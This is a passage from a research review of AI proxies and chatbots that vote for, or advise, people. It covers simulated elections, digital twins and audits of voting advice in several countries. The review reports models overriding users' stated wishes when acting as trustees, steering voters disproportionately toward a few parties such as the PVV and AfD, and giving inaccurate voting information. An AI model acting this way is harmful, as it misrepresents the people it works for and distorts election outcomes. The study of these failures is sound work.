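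Post-training can also make a model more like people if that is its purpose. Centaur, a model trained on an earlier collection of experiments, predicted people's behavior better on new tasks. But when Peng and colleagues built digital twins on Centaur, the twins did worse than those built on GPT.

### How much of the error do users share?

For an election, it helps to split a twin's error on a question into two parts:

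error = B + P

B is the average error over all users, so it is the same for everyone on that question. P is the rest of a particular person's error. Over the whole electorate, the P parts sum to zero by definition, so only B affects the total. The larger B is relative to P, the more correlated users' errors are.

Nobody appears to have directly measured how errors correlate across users of the same model. Zerhoudi's estimate comes closest, but it describes errors shared by models and countries. It concerns whole countries' answers and does not measure how correlated the errors are for two people in the same country.

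The averages that Suchecki and Florès published allow a rough calculation. If the total variance of people's answers to a question counts as 1, the average squared value of B is 0.24 for Gemini. The variance of P follows from the spread of the two sets of answers (1 for people and 0.87 for Gemini) and the correlation between them (0.28):

1 + 0.87 − 2 × 0.28 × √0.87 ≈ 1.35

B therefore makes up 0.24 / (0.24 + 1.35), or about 15%, of the squared error. The same calculation gives 22% for GPT-5-mini. If we take these figures as the correlation r between users' errors, any number of users is equivalent to at most about seven independent users with Gemini and five with GPT-5-mini. Peng and colleagues got a similar result from a different comparison, estimating that the average answer of all their twins was about as reliable as a poll of ten people.

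These figures are only a guide. People's survey answers contain some random variation, which makes P look larger and the shared part look smaller than they are. A fuller record would reduce both parts, but it isn't clear which would shrink faster. Most of the answers were also on scales, and a shift along a scale changes a vote only when it moves someone from yes to no or from no to yes.

The two parts are separate problems. Zhang and Ma used some people's real answers to remove the average error on each personality question. This made the twins' average scores almost exactly right but barely improved the correlations between individual twins and their human counterparts.

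P also includes errors shared by one group of users. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for political moderates. A correction based only on the overall average would leave these differences in place.

### What a survey answer leaves out

All of these studies treat the person's survey answer as the truth, an assumption political scientists have long doubted. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that people answer by averaging whatever considerations come to mind at the moment, so the same person may answer differently on another day. Participants in Park and colleagues' study changed about one in five of their answers when asked again two weeks later.

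A twin's answer that differs from a person's survey answer may therefore be closer to what that person would decide after some thought, or further from it. The survey can't show which, because it records only what the person said at the time.

A model's factual knowledge creates a similar difficulty. Peng and colleagues count it as a distortion when their twins correctly answered factual questions that people got wrong, and it is one if the goal is to predict survey answers. But a voter who misunderstands a ballot measure might want a proxy that interprets it correctly.

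Models may also do better on surveys than they would on a new ballot question. Their training data may include published results from well-known surveys and experiments. Peng and colleagues tested whether twins tend to stick with a preselected option, as people do. The twins did so strongly in a famous version of the experiment but not in a new one. Campaigns also change opinions, and models may not predict those changes. When Zhang and Ma gave models the date and the recent news during the COVID-19 pandemic, the models' predictions hardly improved.

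None of these studies tested how well twins predict considered votes. To do that, researchers would have to let people study a measure and hear the arguments on both sides before deciding, then compare the twins' predictions with those decisions. Comparing twins with votes that people have actually cast would avoid some of the problems of surveys, but many real votes are hasty too.

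## Simulated elections: what happens when proxies cast the votes

Some researchers have tested proxies by having a model fill in ballots for people who actually voted, counting both sets of ballots, and checking whether the same candidate or projects win. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) counts a digital representative as successful if the group reaches the decision it would have reached with the person taking part. By this definition, a proxy can get its user's ballot wrong and still succeed, as long as the mistake doesn't change the outcome.

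### Students, agents and 24 city projects

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) used data from an online experiment in which 180 university students in Zurich voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs. The students chose among 24 city projects, one for every combination of four districts, three categories (nature, culture and transport) and two prices. The researchers gave the same list and instructions to 180 agents running on GPT-4 Turbo and 180 running on Llama 2.

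At first the agents had no information about their voters except that they were students in Zurich. When voters could approve as many projects as they liked, the median student approved ten, and individual students approved anywhere from two to all 24. The median GPT-4 agent approved five and the median Llama agent seven, and the agents varied much less than the students did. GPT-4's agents strongly favored transport projects, especially bicycle projects, and Llama's favored projects for children, but the students had neither preference.

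The researchers then gave each agent its student's survey answers, such as their home district, their favorite category and how much they cared about cost. They scored each agent's ballot against its student's by dividing the number of projects on both ballots by the number on at least one. If each voter picks five projects, random ballots score about 0.13. GPT-4's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30, and a score of 0.30 means slightly more than two shared projects out of five. The correlation between its overall ranking of the projects and the students' ranking also rose, from 0.39 to 0.54, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Llama's correlation rose only from −0.04 to 0.12.

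The survey answers also introduced a new error. GPT-4's agents voted for projects in their own district and favorite category more often than the students did. The students gave only about half of their votes to such projects. This resembles the over-determination that Suchecki and Florès measured in survey answers. If every proxy exaggerates its user's self-interest, projects that benefit the whole city lose votes across the electorate.

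Some errors came from how the projects were listed. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the projects, Llama's collective ranking no longer resembled its earlier one. The new order affected GPT-4 less, but reversing the project numbers raised some of its lowest-ranked projects. Each agent still gave a convincing reason for its vote, so a user who read the explanation for their own ballot would not have noticed the problem, which was visible only in the totals.

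Making the agents' votes more varied did not make them more representative. Raising the model's randomness setting from 1 to 1.5 increased the average difference between two GPT-4 ballots from 0.44 to 0.67, but the collective ranking came no closer to the students' (0.37 instead of 0.39). *CrowdLLM* (2025) reports improving both variety and accuracy on the same data by combining a language model with another kind of generative model.

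### Wrong ballots, mostly right winners

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with more than 50,000 AI personas in 363 simulated elections. Each persona is a model given one real voter's characteristics that votes in that voter's place. The 363 elections are different combinations of models, ballot types, personal data and counting rules. The human votes come from only five occasions: the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, and two votes in the Swiss town of Aarau in 2023.

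Both Aarau votes were part of City Idea, a campaign that let residents decide how to spend 50,000 francs. In a preliminary survey, 3,314 people chose among five hypothetical projects. In the real vote, 1,703 people each distributed ten points over at least three of 33 projects, and the researchers had enough survey data to build personas for 505 of them. The researchers used six language models, all now old, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, and a small neural network for comparison.

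Agreement between a person's ballot and their proxy's is the share of pairs of options, among those on which the person had a preference, where the proxy had the same preference. It averaged 84.5% in the US elections, 28.0% in the five-project vote and 5.68% in the real vote on 33 projects. A proxy that picked three of the 33 projects at random would agree on about 8.5% of such pairs (3/33 × 30/32), so the personas apparently did no better than guessing.

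Party and ideology largely predict how someone votes for president, but no similar fact predicts whether someone in Aarau wants a boule court. The kinds of projects people had said they supported were the most useful information. Leaving them out reduced agreement by 18.1%, compared with 3.5% for leaving out political interests. The personas were also less consistent than people across ballot types. People's choices agreed 97.1% of the time, and GPT-4o mini's agreed 74.3%.

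The personas' winners matched the human winners far more closely than the personas' ballots matched the human ballots. When Majumdar and colleagues counted votes with two proportional rules, agreement on winners averaged 69.9%, which was 31.6% higher than under the simpler rule of funding the most popular projects first.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel, as in a two-way vote. The town then gets the right projects, although hundreds of residents would not recognize their ballots as their own.

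### Equal shares and the advantage of cheap projects

One of the two proportional rules is the method of equal shares, which Aarau also used in the real vote. It divides the budget equally among the voters and lets them spend their shares only on projects they voted for. The supporters of a project split its cost as evenly as they can. In each round, the rule funds the affordable project that requires the smallest payment from any one supporter. (The other rule, Phragmén's, works similarly but gives voters their money gradually.)

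Suppose ten residents have €10,000 to spend. Six of them want a playground for €4,800 and a bike lane for €5,100. The other four want a garden for €3,000. If the town funds the most popular projects first, it builds the playground and the bike lane, and the four garden supporters get nothing. Under equal shares, each resident controls €1,000. The garden's supporters pay €750 each and the playground's supporters pay €800 each, so the town builds both. The six playground supporters then have €1,200 left between them, too little for the bike lane. The town needs an extra rule for spending the remaining €2,200.

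Suppose a proxy misreads one garden supporter. The remaining three control exactly €3,000 and can still pay for the garden. If proxies misread two of the four, the other two can't afford it. Under equal shares, a project can therefore survive some errors, whether shared or random, and it can survive the most when its supporters have much more money than it costs.

In Aarau, each of the 1,703 voters controlled about 29 francs. The cheapest project cost 500 francs, so 18 supporters who had not yet spent their shares could pay for it. If 100 people wanted that project and a model voted for it on behalf of only a third of them, it could still win. The most expensive project, a water playground for 25,000 francs, needed about 850 supporters. However, no counting rule can help a project that a model never picks, and Llama 3 tended to choose from a small set of projects.

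The rule's outcome can also depend on a few votes. A 2020 vote in Helenka, Poland, had a budget of 310,000. In that vote, 403 people approved only a project that cost the whole budget, and 11 approved only one that cost 6,000. Equal shares would have funded the small project and left too little for the large one. If those 11 votes had been proxy errors, they would have blocked the project that 97% of voters wanted.

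Majumdar and colleagues attribute part of the resilience they found to equal shares itself. In a separate test, they removed 80% of the human voters at random, and about 83% of the winning projects still won. A rule this insensitive to missing voters should also be fairly insensitive to badly informed ones. Equal shares also funds more projects, which makes two lists of winners more likely to overlap. When the researchers compared the same number of winners under each rule, its advantage over funding projects in order of popularity fell from 31.6% to 22.8%.

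### Standing in for people who might not vote

The more ambitious claim in the study is that proxies could improve an outcome by voting for people who would otherwise stay at home. To test it, the researchers removed some human voters, replaced some or all of them with proxies, and calculated

recovery = (agreement with proxies − agreement without them) / (1 − agreement without them)

Agreement here measures how closely the winners match those chosen when everyone votes in person. If it is 80% when some people abstain and 90% when proxies vote in their place, the proxies have recovered half of the 20 points lost to abstention.

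Majumdar and colleagues divided likely abstainers into three groups: people with low digital skills, low engagement or low trust in institutions. Under equal shares, proxies for 94 of the 126 low-engagement voters recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement than proxies for randomly chosen voters did. The gain was about 40% for voters with low digital skills and 25% for those with low trust.

Averaged across the three groups, proxies for likely abstainers corrected only 0.71 more projects than proxies for random voters. Proxies for a district's likely abstainers did worse than proxies for random voters in 7 of Aarau's 17 districts with the most-popular-first rule, but in only 2 with equal shares.

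These likely abstainers all came from a group of 252 residents who had voted and completed a survey both before and after the vote, a high level of participation for people meant to represent the disengaged. The researchers identified low trust partly by whether people were satisfied with the result, so some of the "distrustful" may simply have backed losing projects. Real non-voters may want different things, and many would not have filled in the surveys the researchers used to build the proxies.

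The sample may also have made the models look more accurate than they are. About 78% of the people in the Aarau voting data leaned left, and two-thirds were in the top two education levels. In other studies, models predict liberal and educated people best.

Proxies were not always needed, either. In the five-project vote, the method of equal shares chose the same winners with or without the likely abstainers. The small neural network predicted both ballots and winners slightly better than the language models. A town with survey data on its non-voters and real votes from similar people could estimate the missing votes without language-model proxies.

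Majumdar and colleagues propose proxies for people who would like to take part but face an obstacle, not for people who choose not to vote. They want to use proxies to bring these people back into participation, so that the proxies are no longer needed. The comparison with abstention is still useful, because a proxy with a known error rate may represent such a person better than no vote would. This does not mean that proxies should replace people who already vote, and the study found little benefit from doing so.

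### Could a shared bias go unnoticed?

In each of these simulations, all the proxies ran on the same model, so the results already include any bias they shared, and the winners still matched. But comparing lists of winners doesn't separate shared errors from random ones or show the direction of an error.

The US elections show why direction matters. The supplement to the study gives the vote shares of the two main candidates among the survey respondents, from which we can calculate the leader's margin:

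| Election | Respondents' own votes | GPT-3.5 proxies | GPT-4o mini proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 17.8 points | 30.3 points | 25.6 points |
| 2016 | 4.0 points | 14.4 points | 8.8 points |
| 2020 | 16.0 points | 12.3 points | 5.3 points |

The proxies picked the respondents' preferred candidate every time, so both models would get a perfect score if judged only on winners. But in 2016, the margin was off by 10.4 points with GPT-3.5 and by 4.8 points with GPT-4o mini, while the real lead was 4.0 points. Both errors favored the candidate who was already ahead. Either error would have changed the winner if it had gone in the other direction.

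Both models also overstated the leader's margin in 2012 and 2016 and understated it in 2020. Correlated misrepresentation would produce shared errors like these, though three elections and two models from one company are not much evidence. The bias changed direction between 2016 and 2020, so correcting for the 2016 error would have made the 2020 predictions worse.

Researchers could look for shared errors in the Aarau vote by checking whether the gap between each project's real and simulated support shrinks as they add proxies. The study's main agreement figures average over samples of different sizes, which hides any such trend.

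### From a few people's choices to a whole group's

Proxies can also stand in for people who were not surveyed. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested this with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On the website Brazucracia, 267 people made 8,719 pairwise choices among 67 proposals from the programs of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro.

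Without further training, and at their most predictable setting, the models the researchers tried always chose the first proposal in each pair. An electorate of such proxies would vote unanimously for whichever proposal came first. The researchers therefore trained six models on the choices and demographics of half the participants, showing the models each pair in both orders, and had them predict the other half's choices. The best model predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly, and three others predicted about 70%.

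All six models did better, though not in every case, than a rule that always picks proposals from the program of the candidate closest to the person's own politics. They could also predict choices between two proposals by the same candidate, where party loyalty is no help, with 65% to 77% accuracy. The models had therefore learned more than the divide between left and right.

The researchers measured the group's preferences by how often each proposal won its comparisons, then tested how much of the variation in these win rates a small sample could reproduce. A random 5% of participants reproduced about 30% of it. When a model trained on this sample predicted the choices of some of the other participants, the figure rose to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points.

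The gain at 5% is large partly because 5% of 267 people is only 13, a sample so noisy that even a biased model can improve on it. In a city of a million, a 5% sample would be 50,000 people, and their average answers would contain almost no random error, but the model's bias would not shrink with the size of the city. This method therefore looks most useful for small groups or for questions that few people have answered, and much less useful for replacing a good poll.

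The measure also misses some biases. It can't detect a model's tendency to say yes to everything, because each comparison has one winner and one loser. A model's score wouldn't change if it exaggerated the popularity of every well-liked proposal by the same factor.

Two of the other results point to shared errors. A majority vote of the six models did no better than single models, which suggests that they often made the same mistakes. All six were also more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without one. These gaps remained even after the researchers trained the models on equal numbers of people from each group, so unequal numbers in the training sample can't fully explain them.

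Gudiño-Rosero's 2026 thesis reprints the Brazilian experiment and extends the idea from citizens to parties. In the new experiment, agents built from Swiss lawmakers' records discussed legislation and wrote a joint statement for their party. These statements often covered more of a party's internal viewpoints than its official communications did, but mostly for left and center parties. Again, the quality of representation depended on political camp, although this experiment did not involve predicting votes.

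### The same electorate under two instructions

Fulay and colleagues changed the proxies' instructions instead of their information. On contested policies, their trustees followed the models' defaults more often than their delegates did. The change was very uneven across the imaginary voters:

| Voter profiles | Votes matching the default, as delegate | Votes matching the default, as trustee |
|---|---|---|
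| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

(Contested policies only, with the trustee giving most weight to the long term.)

The proxies put Republicans and Democrats 73 percentage points apart when acting as delegates but only 24 points apart when acting as trustees, mostly because the Republican profiles' votes shifted. A trustee system would therefore make the electorate look much less divided than the profiles suggest. On the five topics with an expert consensus, switching from delegates to trustees also raised agreement with the experts from 68% to 87% for Republican profiles and from 79% to 88% for low-income profiles.

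One of the profiles shows how this works. Maria is a Republican manager who values fiscal conservatism and looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare because of her politics. As her trustee, it gave a yes vote 55 points for the short term and 70 for the long term, and a no vote 75 and 50. If w is the weight on the long term, the totals are

yes = 55(1 − w) + 70w = 55 + 15w

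no = 75(1 − w) + 50w = 75 − 25w

The two are equal at w = 0.5. Maria's vote therefore depends on a number the developer chooses. A developer who sets the same number for everyone can change many people's votes at once.

The shift towards the default could have several causes. The researchers interpret it as a sign that the model's own values affect the result when it has to judge what is good for someone. But the trustee prompts are about what a policy would do for one person, whereas the default prompt is about what is good for society. Several of the contested policies, such as public pensions and healthcare, clearly benefit individuals while taxpayers share the costs, so a trustee might favor them.

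The minimum wage results offer some support for this explanation. Claude Sonnet's default was against an increase, but it supported one for 64% of profiles as a delegate and 72% as a trustee. Its estimates of what individuals would gain moved the votes away from its default. If models are more likely to overlook the costs in taxes and prices than the benefits, the proxies could still share an error, but a different one from a liberal default.

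The wording of proposals also affected the votes. The researchers wrote each proposal in two opposite versions, so that voters who agreed with one should reject the other. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini cast 97% of its votes for raising tariffs on most imports in one version and 100% for keeping tariffs low in the other. It did the same with genetically modified food, casting 97% of its votes for a ban and 100% for allowing it. Fulay and colleagues suspect that this model was too weak for the task. The same lean towards "yes" appeared in Spiro's forecasting experiment, and on a ballot it would favor whoever wrote the question.

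The shift towards more immigration also appears in this check, but it is smaller. With the original wording, support for more immigration rose 33 points, from 59% to 92%. When the proposal was to reduce immigration, opposition rose 18 points, from 70% with the models as delegates to 88% with them as trustees, averaged over the four models. The other models also reacted to wording on some topics, but GPT-4o moved strongly towards more immigration with both versions.

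The biographies GPT-4o wrote may contain more consistent political views than real people have. If the delegates exaggerated how often Republicans oppose liberal policies, the jump from 19% to 62% is larger than it would be with real Republicans.

### Why some studies find resilience and others distortion

The disagreement comes partly from the choice of measure. Majumdar and colleagues emphasize who wins, while Fulay and colleagues report how many votes change. The proposal to increase immigration passes with either 59% or 92% support, so judging only by the outcome would make the election look perfectly resilient, even though a third of the votes changed.

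Most of GPT-4o's contested votes in the delegate and trustee experiment had the same majority under both instructions, but some majorities changed where the electorate was nearly divided. Support for less restrictive abortion laws rose from 48% to 71%, and support for letting people eat as much meat as they want fell from 55% to 32%. The US simulations by Majumdar and colleagues produced the right winners, but the 2016 errors were large enough to reverse the result if they had gone the other way. Whether the outcomes held in these studies therefore depended partly on how close the votes were and on which way the errors happened to go.

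A model's errors also depend on the subject of the vote. Political training text contains many arguments about immigration and few about a bread tour in Aarau, so errors are more likely to follow an ideological pattern on national controversies and may be more scattered on a list of 33 small projects. But GPT-4 favored bicycle projects in Zurich, which shows that a model can have strong defaults on local questions too, at least when it has almost no information about the voter.

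The counting rule can determine whether errors change the result. Under the method of equal shares, an inexpensive project can lose many of its recorded supporters and still win. In a parliament elected by proportional representation, however, almost every change in a party's vote share changes its number of seats. When *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) matched German survey respondents with parties, the AI model's advice would have given the far-right AfD 29% of the sample, compared with the 15% who reported voting for it. Some respondents may have concealed an AfD vote, but a model of party positions based on expert ratings matched only 20% of the sample with the party.

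## Audits: voting advice from public chatbots

Most of the simulated elections ran on software that researchers had set up for the purpose, but other teams have tested the chatbots that voters already use. Typically, an auditor describes a voter to a chatbot, asks which party that voter should choose, and compares the answer with a benchmark. The user still casts the vote, but the chatbot must turn a person's views into a choice, as a proxy would.

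### How many voters ask

About half of US adults use AI chatbots, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Estimates of how many use them for elections depend heavily on the question asked. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, cites one survey in which 8% of US adults had used AI for election information and another in which 40% had. Such use can include looking up a candidate's record, which is different from asking whom to vote for.

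Before the Dutch election of October 2025, de León, Votta and colleagues (2025) asked 1,220 citizens how likely they were to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. One in ten said they were likely to, with large differences by age:

| Age | Likely to ask | Might ask | Unlikely to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 64.2% |
| 35–54 | 8.4% | 15.9% | 75.7% |
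| 55 and over | 5.9% | 9.9% | 84.2% |

The researchers convert this to roughly 1.8 million people, but that is a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children. They also suspect that some respondents were too embarrassed to admit it, which would make the survey's figures too low.

### One party for the left and one for the right

The Dutch Data Protection Authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested four chatbots before the same election. They were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025, *Fact check*). The authority compared them with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established online voting aids that ask people roughly 30 questions and match them with the party they agree with most.

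According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the authority used statements from the two voting aids to build profiles of imaginary voters, each designed to fit one party. It built 200 profiles for every party in parliament, according to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien. The authority asked the chatbots for the three best parties for each profile, then checked whether the advice matched that profile's party.

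The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of Greens and Labour, in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the split at 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. Parliament had 15 parties at the time, so with equal numbers of profiles per party, accurate advice would have put one of these two first about 13% of the time. Four other parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB, almost never appeared, even for profiles that matched them perfectly.

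The chatbots sent most progressive left-wing profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most conservative right-wing ones to the PVV, which the authority calls a vacuum-cleaner effect. They hardly ever recommended parties in the center. Joost van der Burgt, the project's manager, suggested that a chatbot picks a party on the voter's side that "seems like a safe choice" and may fail to distinguish between parties that agree on most issues. The Jakarta Post (2025) reports that the authority did not consider the bias deliberate.

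Advice like this can be tolerable for each voter and still badly distort the overall result. Suppose three left-wing parties have 10% support each and agree on nearly everything. If a chatbot sends all their supporters to the same party, each supporter is still matched with a party they mostly agree with. But if everyone follows the advice, that party gets 30% of the vote and the other two get nothing, although the left's combined share stays the same.

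The choice between parties on the same side can also matter a great deal. All the major Dutch parties had ruled out an alliance with the PVV, so conservative voters who switched to it on a chatbot's advice would have given their votes to a party with little chance of governing.

The 56% is not a forecast of an election result, because real parties, unlike those in the test, don't have equal numbers of supporters. Polls showed these two parties on course to win the most seats, so a larger share of real users than of test profiles would have been correctly matched with them. Predicting the effect on an election would require knowing which parties the chatbots recommended to each party's supporters, and how often, weighted by each party's real support.

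StemWijzer and Kieskompas aren't neutral either. Their makers choose the statements and the matching formula, and a poor choice affects everyone who uses the tool. The authority's main argument for them is that voters, researchers and journalists can check how they work, which nobody outside the companies can do with a chatbot.

### Closer matches, and ten extra points for the AfD

In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, William Atkinson and Paul Saproza asked Gemini 3 Flash which party each of 6,022 real survey respondents should vote for. All of the respondents had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. They gave Gemini each person's position on three issues (taxes and social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth) on a scale from 1 to 11, and how important the person found each issue, from 1 to 5.

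As a benchmark, the researchers calculated how well each party j matched each voter:

match = −Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is the party's position according to a survey of political experts, and wᵢ is the importance the voter gives the issue. A perfect match scores zero. A party two steps away from the voter on an issue of maximum importance loses ten points.

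Gemini picked the party with the best score under the formula for about 68% of respondents. Its other choices changed the parties' overall shares. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of respondents, compared with 19% under the formula, and the far-left Die Linke to 2%, compared with 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the center-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Gemini recommended the center-left SPD to most of those matched with Die Linke. As in the Dutch test, the AI usually chose a party on the correct side of the political spectrum, but often not the one that matched best.

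Even so, just over half of the respondents were closer to Gemini's choice than to the party they had voted for. For about a third, the two were the same party, and just over 12% would have had a worse match. The average gain equaled moving about 1.5 steps closer to one's party on an issue of maximum importance. It was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. Advice can therefore lead most voters to a party closer to their views on the issues tested while giving one party far too many votes.

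Three issues leave out much of what people vote on. Someone may want less immigration and still reject the AfD for other reasons. A vote for the AfD would misrepresent that person, however closely their three answers match the party's.

The formula also assumes that voters want the party nearest to their own positions, which is disputed. Some political scientists think voters prefer a party that takes their side strongly, which could explain the extra AfD recommendations. But then Gemini should also have recommended Die Linke more often than the formula did, and it recommended Die Linke less often. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training data, or that Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do.

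Asking about respondents in batches may have contributed to the result. To save time, the researchers uploaded respondents' data in files of 20 and had Gemini fill in a column with one party for each. After entering the AfD for one opponent of immigration, Gemini may repeat that answer for others further down the column, whereas real users ask separately. Reshuffling the files, or asking about some respondents one at a time, would show how much batching affects the answers.

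Chance does not explain the bias. When the researchers repeated the whole test, 15% of respondents (about 900 people) received advice to vote for a different party, but the parties' overall shares were practically identical, so the AfD still had its extra ten points.

### The favored party changes from place to place

An older German study by von der Heyde and colleagues found nearly the opposite bias. According to *Hi Gemini*, GPT-3.5 overestimated support for the Greens and Die Linke when it predicted votes in the 2017 election. That study used a different model and election, gave the model people's party loyalties, and asked it how they had voted rather than how they should vote, so the contrast doesn't show that models have moved to the right. But, as in the simulated US elections, correcting for the older error on Die Linke would have made the newer one worse.

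The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* describes a 2026 study of models from several developers, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. When the models answered questions from Danish candidate tests, their answers all placed them in the center or on the left. The researchers also had chatbots advise fictitious voters, whose views were taken from real candidates' answers. The chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often: the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. A left-leaning default would not by itself produce extra recommendations for Liberal Alliance, so a model's own answers are a poor guide to which parties its advice will favor.

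Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes a study by Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki of Japan's February 2026 election. In the week before the vote, they asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with web search, to recommend parties for 36,300 voter profiles they had created. All five overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party for profiles with left-leaning policy views, although other parties held broadly similar positions. Hall and Miyazaki traced this shared error to a probable source.

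Hall and Miyazaki point to the sources available to the models to explain this. The Communist Party's newspaper, *Akahata*, is free online, while Japan's major news outlets block AI companies' software from reading their sites. The party's pages were among the sources the models cited most, and the models treated them as journalism. A uniform left-wing default could not explain the result, because when the profiles contained no policy views, three of the five models often recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party, and four rarely recommended the Communists.

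Searching the same web pages is another possible cause of shared errors, besides similar training text and post-training. Models from three companies can give the same one-sided advice for this reason, and a voter who switches between them then gains little. Such an error could also appear suddenly, without any change to the models, if a group of newspapers closed its sites to AI.

Media prominence probably explains part of the pattern in the Netherlands and Germany, where the PVV and the AfD get a lot of coverage. It doesn't explain why the Dutch chatbots recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with less coverage, surprisingly often, or why some models in the Danish study never put Venstre first, although it has long been one of the country's largest parties.

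Small local parties seem to be especially disadvantaged. The Dutch authority tested five chatbots before the 2026 municipal elections, and the company blog Beeble reports that fewer than 1% of their recommendations named a specific local party, although such parties often win a significant share of the vote. Specialized services may inherit this kind of problem from their base models. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a minister discussed keus.nl, a voting aid built on Claude, and warned that such models remain unreliable even under very strict instructions.

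### What people see in their own accounts

All these tests pressed the models to name a party, but a chatbot may decline to do so in ordinary use. Just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races and sent questions through their accounts. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

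NPR got lists of candidates from four of five chatbots when it persisted, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). A proxy filling in a ballot can't decline every contest, so the tests that demanded an answer are closer to proxy voting than an ordinary chat is.

The Princeton researchers also tested whether ChatGPT's answers depend on its memory of earlier conversations. Each participant's account received the same questions twice with memory on and twice with it off, so the researchers could separate the effect of memory from the usual variation in ChatGPT's answers. Two AI models from different companies then scored each answer's slant on a seven-point scale from −3 (most favorable to Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to Republicans). The models' input did not indicate which answers had used memory.

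With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, roughly a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. Individual answers could change much more. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory, but with memory the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

These preliminary results are mildly reassuring about correlated misrepresentation, because memory moved Democrats' and Republicans' answers in opposite directions, and such shifts tend to cancel out when answers are added together. But comparing answers with and without memory can't detect a lean that is present in both. If ChatGPT favored one side by half a point in both settings, the difference between the settings would not show it.

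Errors about how to vote seem to be less widely shared among chatbots than errors about whom to vote for. Bot Mutiny also describes a study of seven chatbots in which 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. Claude was wrong one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten, though OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. If both answered the same questions, ChatGPT must have been right on at least two-thirds of those that Claude got wrong. Consulting a second chatbot would help with voting logistics much more than it would have helped a left-wing voter in Japan.

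### From advice to votes

None of these audits measured whether people follow the advice. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites experiments in which conversations with chatbots changed voters' opinions, but we can't infer from this how many people would switch parties because a chatbot named a different one.

The German figures give a sense of scale. Gemini's recommendations gave the AfD about 14 points more than the respondents' own votes had. If a random tenth of the respondents had asked Gemini and all of those had obeyed, the AfD's share would have risen by 1.4 percentage points. If only a quarter of those who asked had obeyed, the rise would have been about 0.35 points. (Real users are not a random tenth, since younger people ask more often.)

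Near an electoral threshold, a much smaller effect can change the result. BSW missed the German threshold by 9,529 votes in 2025, and Gemini hardly ever recommended it. If a tenth of such a party's supporters ask a chatbot, and one in 25 of those follows its advice to vote for another party, the party loses that many votes.

The audits also can't show how a proxy with a long record of its user's conversations would vote. The German test supplied views on three issues and the Japanese one on up to twelve, while a proxy might have years of conversations to draw on. The Princeton study comes closest, but it measured the slant of answers, not whether a recommendation suited the user.

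More information about the user would help with only some of the errors. The Dutch chatbots overlooked the CDA even when a profile matched it perfectly, so they already had enough information about the voter. They seem to have lacked good enough information about the parties, which a user's old conversations are unlikely to provide.

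## Field trials: AI representatives used by real people

In a field trial, people train an AI proxy, let it act for them, and can then say whether it represented them accurately. Most of the audits used imaginary voters, who couldn't give this feedback. The trials so far have been small, and usually nothing important depended on the outcome. Only the Stanford class compared its agents' votes with votes the users had cast themselves.

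### How Habermolt's agents work

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe the platform in full in *HABERMOLT*. When they wrote the paper, the platform had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions in 140 debates. An agent first interviews its user in a casual chat. When the user says something that seems important, the agent adds it to its memory, a plain text document that it uses in every debate. The user can read and edit this memory.

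The user also sets how often the agent looks for new debates. Each time, the agent joins those where it judges that it has enough information about the user, and writes an opinion of two to four sentences from memory. The user may not know the debate exists. Users can also send their agent to a particular debate, and it then interviews them about the topic first. Some people connect an agent they run themselves, with whatever model and instructions they like.

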